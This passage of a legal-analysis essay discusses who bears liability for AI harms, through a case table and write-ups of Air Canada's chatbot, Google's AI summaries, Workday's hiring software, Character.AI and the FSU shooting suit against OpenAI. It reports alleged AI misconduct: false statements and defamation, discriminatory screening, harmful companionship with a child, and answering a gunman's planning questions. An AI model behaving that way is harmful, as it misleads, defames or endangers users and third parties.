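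Proving carelessness can also be expensive, even when a model has clearly malfunctioned. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family may need experts and years of litigation to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction of this kind, much as courts already do for some accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. The rule would help less with a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, because a careful developer's model could make that mistake too.

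Another problem is that a developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, and judges can't easily fix this. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, make the same point about companies' public warnings and expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Staying ignorant doesn't fully protect a developer, since negligence also covers dangers it should have known about, but an outsider may struggle to prove that it should have known. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that government or neutral experts must check developers' safety work before any harm occurs.

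### Five cases at different stages

The cases below come from several areas of law, and only some are about negligence. In the American cases, nobody has yet proved the main allegations at trial.

| Case | Defendant and role | Facts that matter most | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Airline, as deployer | The chatbot was on the airline's website and a passenger relied on it | Decided for the passenger in 2024 |
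| Munich case on search summaries | Google, as developer and deployer | Google's system composed the summaries | Decided against Google in June 2026, but possibly not final |
| Mobley v. Workday | Software vendor, as the employers' agent | Employers allegedly let the software reject applicants | Claims proceeding, with no finding of discrimination |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | App company, as manufacturer, and Google, as technology supplier | The app's alleged design faults and Google's alleged part in building it | Judge let most claims proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
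| Joshi v. OpenAI | OpenAI, as developer and deployer, and the accused gunman, as user | What months of chats revealed about the gunman's plans | No reported ruling on whether the claims can proceed |

### Air Canada and Google: "users could have checked"

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy.

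Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. It saw no reason why a passenger should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. The airline had to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the airline also called its chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But the phrase was the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to, and the tribunal found that position remarkable. If the tribunal had accepted it, Moffatt would have had a claim against software with no money. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by saying an AI system acted autonomously.

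Moffatt lost only money, a kind of loss negligence law often doesn't cover. The claim succeeded because there is an established exception for careless false statements made to someone who reasonably relies on them. The airline's control of its website and Moffatt's reliance on it therefore both supported holding the deployer liable. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether whoever built the chatbot should share the cost.

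In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Both defences appealed to context, since an error does less damage if readers check it. But checking by users does little to protect the person an AI summary describes. Schneier describes a pending Ontario lawsuit by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac can't make readers check the summary, and it may harm him before any of them do.

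Schneier explains the ruling by comparing a telephone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Ordinary search results mostly point to other people's pages, but an AI summary rewrites their content, so Google is more like the newspaper. A similar distinction matters in the United States, where a law called Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. VandeHei and Allen think it probably won't protect chatbots, because the company's own system produces the text.

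The ruling could be expensive. Schneier estimates that there are 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on five trillion searches a year and tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries. This assumes that every search produces a summary. If one search in five did, the figure would be about 3,200, and most of those mistakes would harm nobody. Schneier also includes the condition "if the German ruling holds".

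Google both built and deployed its summaries, so the Munich case, like Moffatt's, doesn't determine how a developer and a separate deployer should divide a loss. Schneier argues more broadly that a company should be responsible for its AI agents as it would be for human staff, because otherwise it could escape liability by replacing people with software. That rule would give the victim someone to sue, and the company could still try to recover some of the money from its supplier.

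### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications, instead of suing the employers. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mobley says the algorithm shut him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

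Workday argued that it only supplies a tool, while its customers set the hiring criteria and make the decisions. This is a version of the claim that whoever controls the context is responsible. Federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer.

Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday, which supplies hiring software, was an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it was an agent to proceed. Derek Mobley had alleged that employers let Workday reject unsuitable applicants, which is traditionally part of an employer's role in hiring. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so it was plausible that no person had been involved. A supplier of spreadsheets would not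 become an agent merely because an employer used one to keep a list of applicants.

The rule extended responsibility to the software's vendor, depending on how an employer uses the software. Workday could count as the agent of an employer that lets the software reject applicants, but as the supplier of a mere tool to one that uses it to store applications. Holding Workday responsible also helps applicants, who would find it hard to sue 100 employers separately when each might know little about how the software works. Employers still have their own duties under discrimination law.

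Judge Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would apparently expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

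These rulings mean only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. He still has to show that the software disadvantaged the protected groups. Comparing results across employers might help identify the cause. The software would be a likely cause if older applicants did unusually badly at nearly every company using it, although the companies might also share a prejudice. If they did badly at only a few, those companies' own settings or past hiring records would be a better explanation.

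### Character.AI as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had released a dangerously designed app to children, with characters that could seem human and have sexual conversations.

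The defendants argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the app was a service rather than a product, which would rule out product liability. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

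That distinction is reasonable for age checks, because a company can add them without changing what the chatbot says to adults. It is harder to apply to a character's manner. If a company trains a chatbot to seem affectionate, the affection is both a design choice and part of the conversation. FIRE, an American free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal on the First Amendment question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that civil liability, like regulation, can threaten free speech.

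Courts have often treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation. The exceptions follow the same logic as the warehouse example. A hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient can't use the patient's suicide as a defence, since the purpose of watching was to prevent it. Garcia's claim depended on whether the company should have guarded against the risk to a vulnerable child, and the judge found that she had alleged enough for the claim to continue.

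The claims against Google matter more for dividing responsibility among companies. Character's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before they left, and Garcia alleged that Google had helped supply what the app needed. Google said it had not designed or run the app. The judge kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

Ramakrishnan notes that courts have been reluctant to hold the supplier of a sound component liable for a defective finished product, because the supplier can't foresee or insure against every use. In general, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the product and this made the product defective. In the clinic example, the model developer would therefore be at greater risk of liability if its engineers had helped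 design the assistant than if it had only sold the chatbot firm access to the model.

Four months after the ruling, Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that Character.AI and Google could have designed their products differently. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury will decide whether she was right. The settlement also means that no appeal court will rule in her case on the questions about speech and products. Other judges may find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

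### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded at least five others. Police detained a student, Phoenix Ikner, who pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Tiru Chabba, who worked for the university's catering company, was one of those killed. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. News From The States reports that she accuses Ikner of battery, and OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence and defective design.

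Chabba was a third party, and Joshi accuses both the user and the company that built and ran the system. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. It gives her side, which no court has tested. She says Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months, many of them about homework, exercise and dating. She says he also described loneliness and depression, and ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist.

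According to the complaint, Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT in the month before the attack covered several school shootings, including an earlier one at the same university. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. He asked how many victims would bring national attention and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT named weekday lunchtimes, and the attack began just before noon. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and what would happen to the shooter. Joshi alleges that OpenAI's system never passed any of this to a human reviewer.

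OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool and said it had shared information about the account with police. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing mainly that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

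The claim that OpenAI could not have known closely resembles the argument from missing context. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) notes that a student who fears school shootings might ask what would happen after one on campus, and that few people who contemplate suicide become mass shooters. Many people ask when a building is busy so they can avoid a queue. A model given any one of these questions alone would usually be right to answer it.

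The questions allegedly came from one account, which is a difficulty for OpenAI. Joshi also says that ChatGPT recalled Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity, which suggests that it could use at least some earlier conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that a company can often judge an account when its model can't judge a request. So missing context may excuse the model's answer to each question without excusing the company's failure to look at the questions together.

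Even so, mass shooters are extremely rare. Suppose that 1 in 10 million users is planning an attack, and that a pattern like the one alleged is 100,000 times as common among planners as among other users. An account that fits the pattern would then have about a 1% chance of belonging to a planner. A service with 100 million users would have ten planners. If five of the ten fitted the pattern, about 500 innocent users would fit it too. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford to review 505 accounts, but sending police to 505 homes would be hard to justify. These figures are invented, and a ratio much below 100,000 would weaken the case even for review.

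OpenAI's argument about a duty to warn doesn't depend on those odds. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. Courts have found such a relationship between psychotherapists and patients, but a chatbot company has far more users than a psychotherapist has patients, and it knows most of them less well. Joshi can answer that her claim is also about what ChatGPT did. A company that increases a danger through its own product has a stronger duty than a bystander who fails to report one.

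Each theory has a problem with causation. If the complaint is about the answers, OpenAI can say that Ikner would have found the same facts elsewhere and attacked anyway, so ChatGPT's marginal risk matters as much in court as it does in policy. The complaint also alleges that his shotgun failed to fire and he switched to a handgun, which makes the shotgun instructions less important to the deaths. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT's friendliness emboldened Ikner, which a search engine could not have done, but the quoted answers about publicity and the student union are factual and don't urge violence.

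If the complaint is about the failure to alert anyone, it hardly matters that the facts were public, because the account's history was private. The timing of the conversations matters more. The user asked about a shooting at the university on the day of the attack, so a reviewer might have had only hours, or less, to read the questions, reach the police and identify the user. Joshi's case is therefore stronger if the previous month's conversations were already alarming enough to require review, though an innocent explanation is also easier to believe for those conversations.

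OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has asked the court to reject that defence. If the judge follows the Garcia ruling, it will be easier to treat OpenAI's alerts and account reviews as product design than to treat the content of ChatGPT's answers that way. A ruling for Joshi at this stage would only allow her to seek evidence and try to prove her claims.

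Other people have sued over the same attack. In the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), filed in July, an injured bystander alleges that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the shooting. Another survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has a separate consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge returned that suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

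State prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder". The comparison doesn't settle the civil case, because a person who knowingly helped a killer would be guilty for what they knew and intended, while Joshi has to show what OpenAI's staff should have noticed and could have done in time.
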